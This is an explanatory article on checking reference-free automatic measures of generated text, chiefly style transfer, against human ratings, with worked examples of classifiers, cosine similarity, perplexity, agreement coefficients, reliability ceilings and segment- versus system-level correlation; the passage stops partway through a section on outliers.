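# Checking automatic measures of generated text against human judgement when there are no reference texts

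## What can be measured when there is no reference text?

Reference-free evaluation is the scoring of computer-generated text without a human-written correct answer to compare it with. Researchers who build systems to translate, summarise or rewrite text need it when a task has many acceptable outputs or no reference exists. Human raters can still judge such outputs, but they are slow and expensive, so evaluators usually use a program instead. The program's score is a proxy, meaning that it stands in for a person's judgement of some quality of the text. Researchers test how well it does this by collecting human ratings of the same texts and comparing them with the program's scores, a process called meta-evaluation.

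Much of the evidence comes from text style transfer, the task of rewriting a text to change one attribute, such as formality or politeness, while keeping the rest of its meaning the same. Reference texts, which are human-written examples of correct output, have long been scarce for this task. In *Style Transfer in Text*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2017) tried to turn the titles of scientific papers into news headlines. They had over 100,000 examples of each, but few news reports had a matching paper, so there were no pairs to provide reference texts.

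### One source text and three rewrites

Suppose a system has to make this message more formal: "hey, my train broke down so i'll be there around 6, sorry!" The message is the source text, and whatever the system returns is the output. Here are three possible outputs.

- The copy: "hey, my train broke down so i'll be there around 6, sorry!"
- The faithful rewrite: "I am sorry to say that my train has broken down, and I now expect to reach you at about six."
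- The altered rewrite: "Please accept my apologies. Owing to the failure of my train, I shall arrive at approximately nine o'clock."

Evaluators of style transfer usually rate three qualities. Style strength is how far the output shows the requested style, content preservation is how far it keeps the meaning that should not change, and fluency is how natural and well formed it is. Mir, Felbo and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text*, explained why a system needs a score on each. A system can change the sentiment of a review but also change the place names, or it can keep the content but repeat "the" over and over. A system that copies its input too closely will score well on content preservation and probably on fluency, but will change the style little or not at all.

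Suppose someone has also written a reference text: "Please accept my apologies: my train has failed and I shall arrive at approximately six o'clock." The simplest comparison is lexical overlap, measured here as the share of the output's words that also occur in the other text, with each word matching only once. The ratings in the table are illustrative, on a scale from 1 to 5, but the overlaps are actual counts.

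| Output | Style strength | Content preservation | Fluency | Overlap with source | Overlap with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 | 5 | 4 | 100% | 17% |
| Faithful rewrite | 4 | 5 | 5 | 19% | 33% |
| Altered rewrite | 5 | 2 | 5 | 11% | 67% |

The altered rewrite, which gets the hour wrong, has twice the reference overlap of the faithful one, because it happens to share the reference's phrasing and the wrong hour changes only one word. A single reference can mislead because it is one person's choice among many good sentences. *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) makes this objection to reference-based scoring of rewrites. More references help, but researchers do not always use the ones they have. Two groups published additional references for Yelp reviews, a popular dataset for style transfer. *A Call for Standardization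 and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues, 2023) found that only six of the 30 papers that could have used them did.

Without a reference, an evaluator can compare the output with its source or score the output by itself. Comparison with the source suits content preservation, since the meaning comes from the source. But a change of style requires a change of words, and word overlap with the source falls with those changes as well as with real errors. In the table, the copy scores 100%, and the faithful rewrite scores much closer to the altered one than to the copy. Mir and colleagues raised this objection to BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts matching runs of words as well as single words. Scores of the output by itself suit fluency and style strength, but they cannot detect the wrong hour, because nothing in the altered rewrite shows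 that six was correct.

Some measures that score a text by itself still depend on something outside it. *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) sorts evaluation criteria by what the evaluator compares the output with: nothing, the input, a set of target outputs, or some outside frame of reference. It puts perplexity, the usual automatic score for fluency, in the last group, because the score depends on the language model that computes it. A style classifier likewise depends on the texts it was trained on.

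Papers don't always agree on what to call the qualities in the table or what the names mean. Belz and colleagues quote three papers that all report "fluency". One assessed the fluency of questions without defining it, another meant grammatical form, and the third meant grammar together with correct logic. Mir and colleagues preferred "naturalness", whether a text could pass as human writing, and treated fluency as a part of it. The list of three qualities is also changing. Jangra and de Wynter (2026), in *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, drop fluency, arguing that language models now write fluently. Their systems imitate the style of a sample text, and the output is rated for style, factual accuracy, usability and "leakage", meaning content wrongly carried over from the sample.

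### How a program turns text into a score

A style classifier is a program that has learned from labelled texts to give the probability that a new text has a certain style. Take a toy classifier for formality that stores one weight per word. "Hey" has a weight of −2.0 and "sorry" −0.4; on the formal side are "apologies" at 1.5, "owing" at 1.0, "shall" at 0.8, "approximately" at 0.7, "expect" at 0.6 and "reach" at 0.4. All other words weigh nothing. The program adds up the weights to a sum s and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

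p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The copy has a sum of −2.4, which gives it a probability of 0.08 of being formal. The faithful rewrite has a sum of 0.6, which gives 0.65, and the altered rewrite has a sum of 4.0, which gives 0.98. The program learns the weights by working through thousands of texts already labelled "formal" or "informal". After each text, it shifts the weights slightly to make the correct label more probable. Neural classifiers replace the word weights with several layers of calculation, which lets them take word order into account, but they generally convert the result to a probability in a similar way.

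Fu and colleagues used such a network with a threshold of 0.5 and reported the share of outputs classified as the target style. They added a content score because a system can reach 100% on the classifier by producing only words typical of the target style. The classifier's probability reflects how strongly the evidence points to one label, so a text at 0.98 need not be more formal to a human reader than one at 0.90. Pauli and colleagues list this as a drawback of classifiers, along with the need for training data in every new style.

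The common alternative to counting words when measuring content is the sentence embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that represents a text. A trained program, called an encoder, assigns these vectors so that similar texts tend to have vectors that are close together. Fu and colleagues built theirs from existing 100-number word vectors, which another group had derived from six billion words of text. For each of the 100 positions, they took the minimum, mean and maximum across the words in the sentence, then joined the results into one 300-number vector. Many later encoders take in the whole sentence and return its vector directly.

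Cosine similarity then measures how nearly two vectors point the same way. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (|u| × |v|)

Suppose the source has the vector (2, 1) and the output has the vector (1, 2). Their dot product is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. Each vector has length √(4 + 1) = √5, so the cosine is 4 / 5 = 0.8. An output at (4, 2) would score 1, because it points in the same direction as the source and the cosine doesn't depend on length. An output at (−1, 2) is at a right angle to the source and would score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, and no single entry represents "the hour of arrival". How much the vector moves when the hour changes from six to nine depends on what the encoder learned.

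Perplexity comes from a language model, a program that gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) in view of the tokens before it. The evaluator feeds the output through the model, notes the probability of each token that actually occurs, and computes

PPL = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose that a four-token sentence has probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/16. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, which evaluators take as a sign of fluency. If the last token had a probability of 1/4096 instead, the perplexity would quadruple to 16, and that token could as easily be an unusual surname as a grammatical error. Mir and colleagues reviewed the practice in 2019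 and noted that nobody had established how perplexity relates to human judgements of style-transfer outputs.

### What it means to validate a proxy

None of these calculations includes a human opinion of the text being scored, so validation compares their results with human ratings. Jangra and de Wynter followed the usual order of work in their study. They first chose four qualities and a rating scale for each. They then gathered about 1,000 items in each of ten languages and had models rewrite every item twice, using nine models so that no single model's habits would dominate. Three people rated each rewrite on all four qualities. The researchers ran 32 proxies on the same rewrites and compared the scores with the human ratings. The standard comparison is a correlation coefficient, which measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, but Jangra and de Wynter think it is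 a poor one and propose a replacement.

Whether a proxy is good enough depends on its use. A proxy that ranks whole systems correctly on average may still misjudge many single outputs, which matters little for ranking systems but a good deal for filtering outputs. The result is also evidence only about the kind of text in the sample. If every rewrite in the sample kept its meaning, no comparison could show whether the proxy detects lost meaning. Ostheimer and colleagues knew of no study of whether a validation on one style-transfer task holds for another.

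Two separate things can go wrong with a score, and Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, take the vocabulary for them from educational testing. They treat an observed score X as a true score T plus a random error E. Reliability is the share of the variation in X that comes from T:

reliability = variance of T / variance of X

Random error averages out over repeated measurements, but systematic error remains and reduces validity, the degree to which a score supports the conclusions people draw from it. A cosine from a fixed encoder is the same each time the evaluator computes it, yet it may fail to reflect a wrong hour in the text every time. Its average over a test set can also vary with the choice of texts, which Xiao and colleagues count as a separate source of unreliability. Agreement with human ratings is evidence of what they call concurrent validity,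 agreement with a measure that people already accept.

The expected correlation between a proxy and human ratings cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the proxy has a reliability of 0.9 and the ratings have a reliability of 0.5, the maximum is √0.45, or about 0.67. A modest correlation may therefore come from raters who are careless or disagree with each other, as well as from a bad proxy.

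The distinction also applies to LLM judges, which are large language models that evaluators prompt to rate or compare outputs. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) recommends testing them both for consistency over repeated runs and for agreement with independent human ratings. Its title uses "reliability" to mean trustworthiness. In test theory, consistency is a form of reliability, and the property it does not guarantee is validity.

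### How often researchers check

Ostheimer and colleagues reviewed 89 style-transfer papers from leading conferences and journals. Of these, 21 used only automatic scores, and 33 used at least one unvalidated score. The papers used 35 different measures of content preservation, 15 of them validated, and 23 of style strength, 14 of them validated. The most common content measure was BLEU against the source, used in 33 papers, while six used cosine similarity of sentence embeddings. The most common style measures were two text classifiers, TextCNN (24 papers) and fastText (13 papers). Of the 45 papers that scored fluency automatically, 40 used perplexity, and 19 papers did not report how the language model had been trained.

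Those counts are generous, because Ostheimer and colleagues treated a score as validated for every style-transfer task once someone had validated it for one, and they counted perplexity as validated even though earlier studies disagreed about it. The human evaluations had problems too. *A Review of Human Evaluation for Style Transfer* (2021), which covers 97 papers, found that researchers often didn't fully specify their rating protocols.

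*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and much larger survey that covers text generation as a whole. It used language models to read 14,171 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and analysed 3,334 of them on the 30 most common generation tasks. On a sample of 110 papers, the models' readings matched those of human readers about 95% of the time on whether a paper used LLM judges and 90% on human evaluation, but only about 75% on automatic metrics, so the survey's figures for automatic metrics are less reliable.

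About 95% of the papers used automatic metrics throughout the period. The share using LLM judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. LLM judges do not seem to be simply replacing human raters, since papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely to report human evaluation as papers without one, after adjustment for year, task and venue. The older metrics BLEU and ROUGE, which count shared words, are still among the most common, ahead of perplexity and BERTScore, which compares word embeddings.

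Papers seldom state which quality these metrics are meant to measure. In a hand-checked sample of 50 papers with 183 uses of a metric, two annotators agreed on a stated target quality for only 21% of the uses. When papers did name a target for perplexity, one named fluency, another coherence and a third style. A metric without a stated target is hard to validate because nobody knows which human rating to compare it with.

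Yang and colleagues counted validation only for LLM judges, so their figures do not cover classifiers, embeddings or perplexity. In 2025, 16% of papers compared an LLM judge with human ratings, which is roughly a third of the papers that used one. This supports the argument in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) that researchers were adopting LLM judges faster than they were scrutinising them. Cost explains only part of the gap, because 179 papers over the whole period used both an LLM judge and human raters but reported no comparison between them. Of those papers, 76% had measured at least one quality both ways.

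## How reliable are the human judgements that proxies are checked against?

Human ratings contain errors too. Two people may give the same rewrite a 3 and a 5, and the same person may rate it differently on different days. Carelessness and unclear questions are two causes.

### How researchers collect ratings

Most human evaluations of style transfer use direct rating, in which a rater sees one output and scores it. The usual tool is a Likert scale, which might run from 1 ("not at all formal") to 5 ("very formal"). *A Review of Human Evaluation for Style Transfer* found 45 papers with direct ratings of content preservation. Of these, 25 used a scale from 1 to 5, and the others used scales with three to ten points.

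In relative rating, raters compare outputs instead. In the simplest form, pairwise preference, they pick the better of two. Raters don't need to agree on what a score of 4 means, but their answers only rank the outputs. For example, a rater who prefers the faithful rewrite of the train message to the altered one hasn't said whether either is good.

A continuous scale lets raters mark any point on a line, for example from 0 to 100. *A Review of Human Evaluation for Style Transfer* describes how machine translation researchers switched from relative judgements to continuous scales. A 2013 study had found that raters agreed more with each other, and with their own earlier judgements, on continuous scales than on the usual five- or seven-point ones. No format dominates in newer work. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 on generating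 longer texts. Yes-or-no judgements appeared in 26% of them, pairwise comparisons and Likert scales in 22% each, and other numeric scales in 21%.

Among the papers that reported the number of raters, the median was three. The median sample was 170 texts, and none of the 284 papers used a power analysis to calculate how many texts were needed to detect a difference of a given size.

Researchers also choose between experts and crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. According to *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), the combined labels of non-experts can be very reliable on general tasks such as judging sentiment, while legal texts often need experts. But a uniform group of experts may agree because its members share a bias. Pay also affects reliability, since a flat rate per item rewards speed over care.

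### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of consistency is raw agreement, the share of cases in which raters give the same answer, but it can be high by chance. Two raters who each call 95% of texts "fluent" at random will agree 90.5% of the time. Agreement coefficients correct for this chance agreement.

Fleiss' kappa applies when n raters each sort the same N texts into categories. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard definition. If nᵢⱼ raters put text i in category j, the share of rater pairs that agree on the text is

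Pᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ(nᵢⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

The average of Pᵢ over all texts is the observed agreement, P. The agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is the sum of the squared shares of each category in all the ratings. Then

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose three raters each rate four rewrites as having lost the meaning (1), kept part of it (2) or kept all of it (3).

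| Rewrite | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 of 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 of 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 3 |

The observed agreement is (1 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1) / 4, or 0.667. The twelve ratings are four 1s, three 2s and five 3s, so chance agreement is (4/12)² + (3/12)² + (5/12)², or 0.347. Kappa is therefore (0.667 − 0.347) / (1 − 0.347), or 0.49.

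Kappa treats the scores as unordered labels, so a 2 against a 3 counts as heavily as a 1 against a 3. Krippendorff's alpha can take the distance into account:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the average distance between two ratings of the same text, and Dₑ is the average distance between any two ratings in the table. With squared differences as the distance, Dₒ is 0.333 and Dₑ is 107/66, or 1.621, which gives an alpha of 0.79. The same twelve ratings look good by alpha but mediocre by the other coefficient, because every disagreement was a single step. Alpha also works when some raters have skipped some texts, which Fleiss' kappa does not allow.

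Both coefficients can fall sharply when one answer dominates. Suppose two raters agree on 94 of 100 rewrites, and each calls three of the other six fluent. Kappa is 0.88 if they agree that 47 are fluent and 47 are not, but 0.37 if they agree that 92 are fluent and two are not. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to both coefficients. James adds that verbal grades such as "moderate" and "substantial" have no universally accepted thresholds.

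### Changing the question can raise agreement

Mir and colleagues tested whether better questions would make raters more consistent. They used three systems that reverse the sentiment of Yelp reviews. Three raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged 244 texts for each quality and each system.

Raters of content preservation are supposed to ignore changes of style, but they may not agree on which words carry the style. Mir and colleagues trained a simple sentiment classifier, collected the words with the largest weights and replaced them with a placeholder, so "the pasta was horrible" would become "the pasta was [style word]". Agreement between raters, measured by average Fleiss' kappa, rose from 0.173 to 0.297, and it rose by at least 0.12 for every system.

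That is still low agreement, and masking also hides any change of meaning within the masked words. Masking suits sentiment, where the style depends mostly on a few words. In the formal rewrite of the train message, almost every word has changed, so a mask would leave little to compare.

Mir and colleagues showed raters the source and the output without saying which was which, and asked which was more natural. Agreement between raters (kappa) averaged 0.526. To compare this with ordinary five-point ratings, they divided those ratings into "natural" and "unnatural". Kappa was then 0.170 with the cut at 3 and 0.312 with the cut at 2.

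Agreement varied widely around the average. Kappa for the pairwise question was 0.741 on one system's outputs but 0.259 on another's, little more than the 0.201 that five-point ratings reached there with the lower cut. Comparison with the source did not improve agreement on style strength. A pairwise question is therefore worth trying in a pilot study, but it does not reliably improve agreement.

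### What papers report about their raters

Readers often can't judge the quality of published ratings. *A Review of Human Evaluation for Style Transfer* covered 97 papers, of which 69 used human raters. It was unclear who the raters were in 45% of these evaluations, and 42% did not specify how many people rated each text. Only 20% of the papers reported an agreement statistic, and only four released the ratings. Ostheimer and colleagues applied a stricter test, which required details such as the raters' background, their incentives and the questionnaire, and 67 of 68 papers with human evaluation failed it.

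In Mei and colleagues' newer sample, 46% of papers reported agreement between raters. That is better than the 20% in the older review, though the two reviews cover different tasks. Only about half of the papers gave the guidelines for raters, and 22% described any procedure for ensuring the quality of the ratings. Papers that used human ratings to check LLM judges were not noticeably better documented than the rest. These figures are generous, because the reviewers gave credit for any information at all. The reviewers' own coders also found it hard to be consistent. On yes-or-no questions about what a paper reported, they matched the agreed answer 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51.

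### Raters who use AI

Crowd workers can now pass their tasks to a language model. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of these, 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 of those 100 had noticed answers written by a language model. The most common clues were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, each named by 28 of the 44. The survey did not cover numerical ratings, which would be harder to check because they have no writing style to examine.

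Seeing a language model's suggestions can change the labels people choose. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 people to label conversation excerpts by theme, with five people per excerpt. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by a language model. The majority's labels covered 40% of those GPT-4 had chosen when people worked without suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they saw them, depending on how the suggestions were displayed.

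The researchers then used the majority labels to grade GPT-4, the model that had made the suggestions. Its average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although its own labels were the same in both cases. Shared suggestions also make raters agree more with each other, so an agreement coefficient would not reveal this effect. These participants were shown the suggestions openly, and secret use of AI may have different effects. Still, a validation that relies on AI-assisted ratings could partly measure a model's agreement with itself.

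Crowd workers can be unreliable judges even when they don't use AI. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) blocked copying and pasting and screened for bots, yet its 165 American crowd workers agreed less with the study's other human annotators than language models did.

### How rater noise limits a correlation

Random errors are the reason that the correlation between a proxy and human ratings has a ceiling. If the errors in the human ratings H and the proxy scores P are independent of each other and of the true scores, they increase the variance of H and P but not the covariance between them. The observed correlation is then

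r(H, P) = r(true H, true P) × √(reliability of H × reliability of P)

Random error in human ratings lowers their correlation with a proxy. The expected correlation is the correlation between the true scores multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. A fixed program gives the same score to the same text every time, so its reliability is 1. The correlation between the true scores can't exceed 1 either, so the highest correlation a proxy can be expected to reach is the square root of the human ratings' reliability. If that reliability is 0.64, even a perfect proxy will reach a correlation of only √0.64, or 0.8. An observed correlation of 0.6 would then correspond to 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75, with error-free ratings.

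Averaging over more raters lifts the ceiling, because independent errors partly cancel. If one rating has a reliability of r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k ratings:

reliability of the mean = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The table starts from a single-rating reliability of 0.37, for which three raters give the 0.64 of the example.

| Raters per text | Reliability of the mean | Highest possible correlation |
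|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, measured how averaging ratings affects reliability, using a dataset in which 13 people rated the similarity of 353 pairs of words. A single rating had a reliability of 0.59, while the mean of all 13 had 0.95. They then collected two new sets of ratings for the same pairs. Single ratings from the two sets agreed with an alpha of 0.574, and means of 13 ratings agreed with an alpha of 0.940. They recommend reporting the reliability of single ratings, which describes the rating process, along with the reliability of the means, which describes the data people use.

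The usual estimate of reliability is the intraclass correlation, which compares the variation between texts with the variation between ratings of the same text. A kappa for unordered labels is a different quantity, so Mir and colleagues' kappa of 0.297 cannot be used in the formula.

Researchers often treat the agreement between two humans as the upper limit for a program. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, shows that this limit is too low when the program is compared with an average of several raters, which contains less noise than one person's scores. In a dataset of essays by English learners, two raters agreed with each other at 0.501 on average, measured by a form of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. A scorer built on the language model BERT reached 0.538 against the raters' average. Uto estimates that a scorer with one human's level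 of error would reach 0.577 against that average, and a perfect one 0.816. By this estimate, the BERT scorer was less accurate than a single human rater, even though its score was higher than the agreement between two raters.

All of this assumes that the errors are independent. If every rater favours long essays, the raters will agree partly because of that bias, and the estimated reliability will be too high. Uto notes that the true ceiling may then be lower than the calculated one. A proxy that also favours length can look better than it is. The same problem arises when raters use AI help and the proxy is a model similar to the one that helped them.

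### Is disagreement an error or a difference in taste?

The ceiling formula treats any difference between a rating and the true score as noise. Suppose half the readers find "Please accept my apologies" properly polite and give it a 5, while the other half find it stiff and give it a 2. The mean is 3.5, a score that nobody gave. More raters would make the mean more precise, but the two groups would still disagree.

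If the disagreement is error, the mean is the right target, and a proxy that returns 3.5 is correct. If the disagreement reflects taste, the proxy needs to be validated against something other than the mean. Researchers could test it separately against each group of readers, or test whether it predicts the whole spread of ratings. Either test requires them to keep the individual ratings and record who gave them. Uto defines the true score as the expected score over a population of raters, so it may differ between populations.

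Evidence suggests that some disagreement is real. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, new crowd workers disagreed more on texts that had already divided other annotators. The chance that two randomly drawn labels differed was 10 percentage points higher on those texts than on texts with unanimous labels. Carelessness alone would not explain why the same texts divided both groups. The cause could still be unclear instructions or ambiguous wording as well as taste, so James recommends examining who disagrees and on what.

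Agreement between raters also depends on which quality they are judging. In *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (2022), pairs of raters agreed most on content, less on fluency and least on style. A rater who misses that a rewrite changed six o'clock to nine has made a mistake, whereas how formal a sentence sounds depends partly on the reader. The mean rating is therefore a safer target for content preservation than for style strength. A validation for style strength also needs to state whose judgement the proxy is meant to predict.

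### Ratings bunched at one end of the scale

Reliability also depends on how much the texts vary in quality. Suppose the raters' errors have a variance of 0.5. In a sample of good and bad rewrites whose true scores have a variance of 1.5, reliability is 1.5 / 2.0, or 0.75, and the ceiling is 0.87. If nearly all the rewrites are good, the variance of the true scores might be only 0.25. With equally careful raters, reliability is then 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.33, and the ceiling drops to 0.58.

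If only five rewrites in a sample of 100 contain serious errors, a proxy's correlation with human judgements depends heavily on how it scores those five, and adding or removing one can change the result considerably. Such samples are common because a random sample from a good system contains few failures, and 62% of the style-transfer evaluations in *A Review of Human Evaluation for Style Transfer* drew their texts at random. In the ten-language study by Jangra and de Wynter, ratings for factual accuracy and leakage clustered at the good end of the scale.

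Researchers can add failures to a test set on purpose. Pauli and colleagues built a set of 500 rewrites, asking for a large style change in some and inserting content errors in others. Three workers rated each rewrite, and their agreement on content preservation, measured by alpha, was 0.768. Style strength ratings still averaged 4.27 out of 5 because nearly all the rewrites were meant to succeed in style. The set is therefore better suited to testing measures of content than of style. A test set built this way also has more errors than a real system would make, so a proxy's correlation with human ratings may be higher or lower on it than on ordinary outputs.

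## How is agreement between a proxy and people calculated?

When every output has a human rating and a proxy score, researchers can use any of several statistics to measure how well the two match, and their choice can change the conclusion. In this invented example, two systems, A and B, each rewrote the same three source texts. People rated the outputs from 1 to 5, and the proxy scored them from 0 to 1.

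| Source text | A: human | A: proxy | B: human | B: proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.70 |

Both the proxy and people score B higher than A on every text. Within each system, though, the proxy gives its highest score to the output that people liked least. A style classifier could behave like this if B used more formal words than A but both systems used most of their formal words in their worst outputs.

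### Correlation coefficients

Pearson's r measures how close the points would lie to a straight line on a graph of proxy scores against human ratings. With h for a human rating, p for a proxy score and a bar for a mean, the formula is

r = Σ(h − h̄)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

Pearson's r runs from −1 (a perfect falling line) to 1 (a perfect rising line), and 0 means no linear relationship. For the six outputs, the means of the two sets of scores are 3 and 0.5. The products of the paired deviations from these means add up to 1.4, and the squared deviations add up to 10 and 0.58, so r is 1.4 / √(10 × 0.58), or 0.58.

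Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r calculated on ranks instead of scores, so it measures how similarly people and the proxy order the outputs. Tied outputs each get the average of their ranks. Listed down the table for A and then for B, the human ranks are 1, 2, 3.5, 3.5, 5 and 6, and the proxy ranks are 3, 2, 1, 6, 5 and 4. ρ is therefore 7 / √(17 × 17.5), or 0.41.

Kendall's τ starts from pairs of outputs, and six outputs make 15 pairs. A pair is concordant if people and the proxy prefer the same output, and discordant if they prefer different ones. Here 8 pairs are concordant, all of them between an A output and a B output. Another 6 are discordant, all of them within one system. In the remaining pair, people gave both outputs a 3. If C is the number of concordant pairs and D the number of discordant ones, the basic version is

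τ-a = (C − D) / all pairs = (8 − 6) / 15 = 0.13

Ties prevent τ-a from reaching 1, so τ-b adjusts the denominator:

τ-b = (C − D) / √(pairs not tied by people × pairs not tied by the proxy) = 2 / √(14 × 15) = 0.14

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the proxy puts in the right order, here 8 of 15, or 53%. Without ties, it equals (τ + 1) / 2, so it gives the same information as τ but is easier to read. Random guessing would score 50% on average.

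Only Pearson's r depends on the distances between scores. Suppose people rate five outputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a classifier gives them 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.99. Both orders are the same, so ρ and τ are both 1, but r is 0.81 because the classifier's scores rise unevenly. Classifier probabilities often bunch near 0 and 1.

Pearson's r is also more sensitive to extreme values than Kendall's τ. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) added one distant point to a small set of noisy scores and got an r of 0.99 and a τ of 0.82. They recommend reporting both coefficients when a linear relationship and a correct order both matter.

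### Agreement on labels

Sometimes a proxy only has to sort outputs into categories, such as "acceptable" and "not acceptable". Suppose a human rating of 3 or more counts as acceptable, and so does a proxy score of 0.5 or more. The human and proxy categories differ only for A's third output, so the percentage agreement is 5 out of 6, or 83%.

Cohen's kappa corrects the observed agreement of 0.83 for chance in the same way as Fleiss' kappa, but it applies to exactly two raters and calculates chance agreement from how often each rater accepts or rejects outputs. People accept 4 of the 6 outputs and the proxy accepts 3, so chance agreement is (4/6 × 3/6) + (2/6 × 3/6), or 0.5. Kappa is then (0.83 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.67.

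That kappa looks good even though the proxy gets every comparison within a system wrong. The labels don't show those mistakes because most of them happen on one side of the cut-off. Kappa also depends on the cut-off, and would fall to 0.40 if the proxy's cut-off were 0.75 instead.

Kappa also works for choices between two outputs. Jangra and de Wynter used it to test whether a proxy preferred the same rewrite in each pair as people did. They included only pairs with a clear human preference, which left 527 pairs for style and 251 for factual accuracy.

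| Measure | Six outputs | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.58 | How close the scores come to a straight-line relationship |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.41 | How similar the two rank orders are |
| Kendall's τ-a | 0.13 | How far correct pairs outnumber wrong ones, as a share of all pairs |
| Kendall's τ-b | 0.14 | The same, with an adjustment for ties |
| Pairwise accuracy | 53% | How often the proxy orders a pair correctly |
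| Percentage agreement | 83% | How often the labels match |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.67 | How far the labels match beyond chance |

### Single outputs and whole systems

The values in the table are calculated from single outputs, which researchers call the segment level. At the system level, they average each system's ratings and proxy scores before comparing them. System A has a mean rating of 2 and a mean proxy score of 0.20, while B has 4 and 0.80, so B is better by both measures.

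Segment-level results also depend on how researchers group the outputs. They can pool all the outputs, as in the table. They can also group them by system or by item (all the outputs for one source text), calculate a correlation within each group, and average the results.

| Comparison | Pearson's r | Use it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs pooled | 0.58 | Filtering a mixture of outputs from many systems |
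| Grouping by system | −1 | Finding the bad outputs of one system |
| Grouping by item | 1 | Choosing the best of several outputs for one text |

These twelve numbers therefore support using the proxy to choose between A and B, but not to filter B's outputs. An engineer who used it to discard B's worst outputs would discard the best ones instead. The pooled value of 0.58 doesn't show how well the proxy works for either purpose, because it mixes differences between systems with differences within them.

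With pooling, a program could also correlate with human ratings without examining any output, by predicting how hard each source text is to rewrite. Grouping by item prevents this because every output in a group has the same source. But each group contains only as many points as there are systems, so with two systems, as here, r within a group can only be 1 or −1 unless there is a tie.

The names of these groupings are easy to confuse. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) use "item level" for what Deutsch and colleagues call "group-by-system", and "input level" for "group-by-item". They also found that some studies don't clearly describe their grouping. A paper that reports only "a correlation of 0.58 with human ratings" omits the grouping, which could reverse the meaning of that figure.

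In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) calculate agreement separately for each pair of systems. For each text, they subtract one system's score from the other's, then correlate the human differences with the proxy's differences. They square the correlation to estimate how much human rating work the proxy could save. In the six-output example, B leads by 2 points in the human ratings and by 0.60 on the proxy for every text, so the differences don't vary and the correlation is undefined.

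### Systems that are far better or worse than the rest

Much of the research on these measures comes from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which has compared proxies with human ratings every year since 2007. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) examined the results of the 2019 competition, in which the main measure of agreement was Pearson's r at the system level.

One proxy, YiSi-2, needs no reference text because it compares a translation with its source, using word embeddings that cover both languages. Across 22 English–German systems, its correlation with human ratings was 0.92. Two of the systems were outliers, with quality far from that of the others. Without them, the correlation was −0.01. YiSi-2 gave a low score to a very bad system, but its scores for the other 20 had no linear relationship with human ratings.

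Outliers can also hide agreement. On translations from Gujarati into English, most proxies scored one poor system too highly, and removing that system raised BLEU's correlation with human judgement from 0.83 to 0.97. Mathur and colleagues consider it unwise to report only the correlation without outliers, because the proxies' mistake still matters. Reporting both correlations shows how much the result depends on one or two systems.

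The usual way to find outliers is to count how many standard deviations each score lies from the mean, but an extreme score shifts the mean and inflates the standard deviation. Mathur and colleagues use medians instead:

MAD = 1.483 × median of |s − median(s)|

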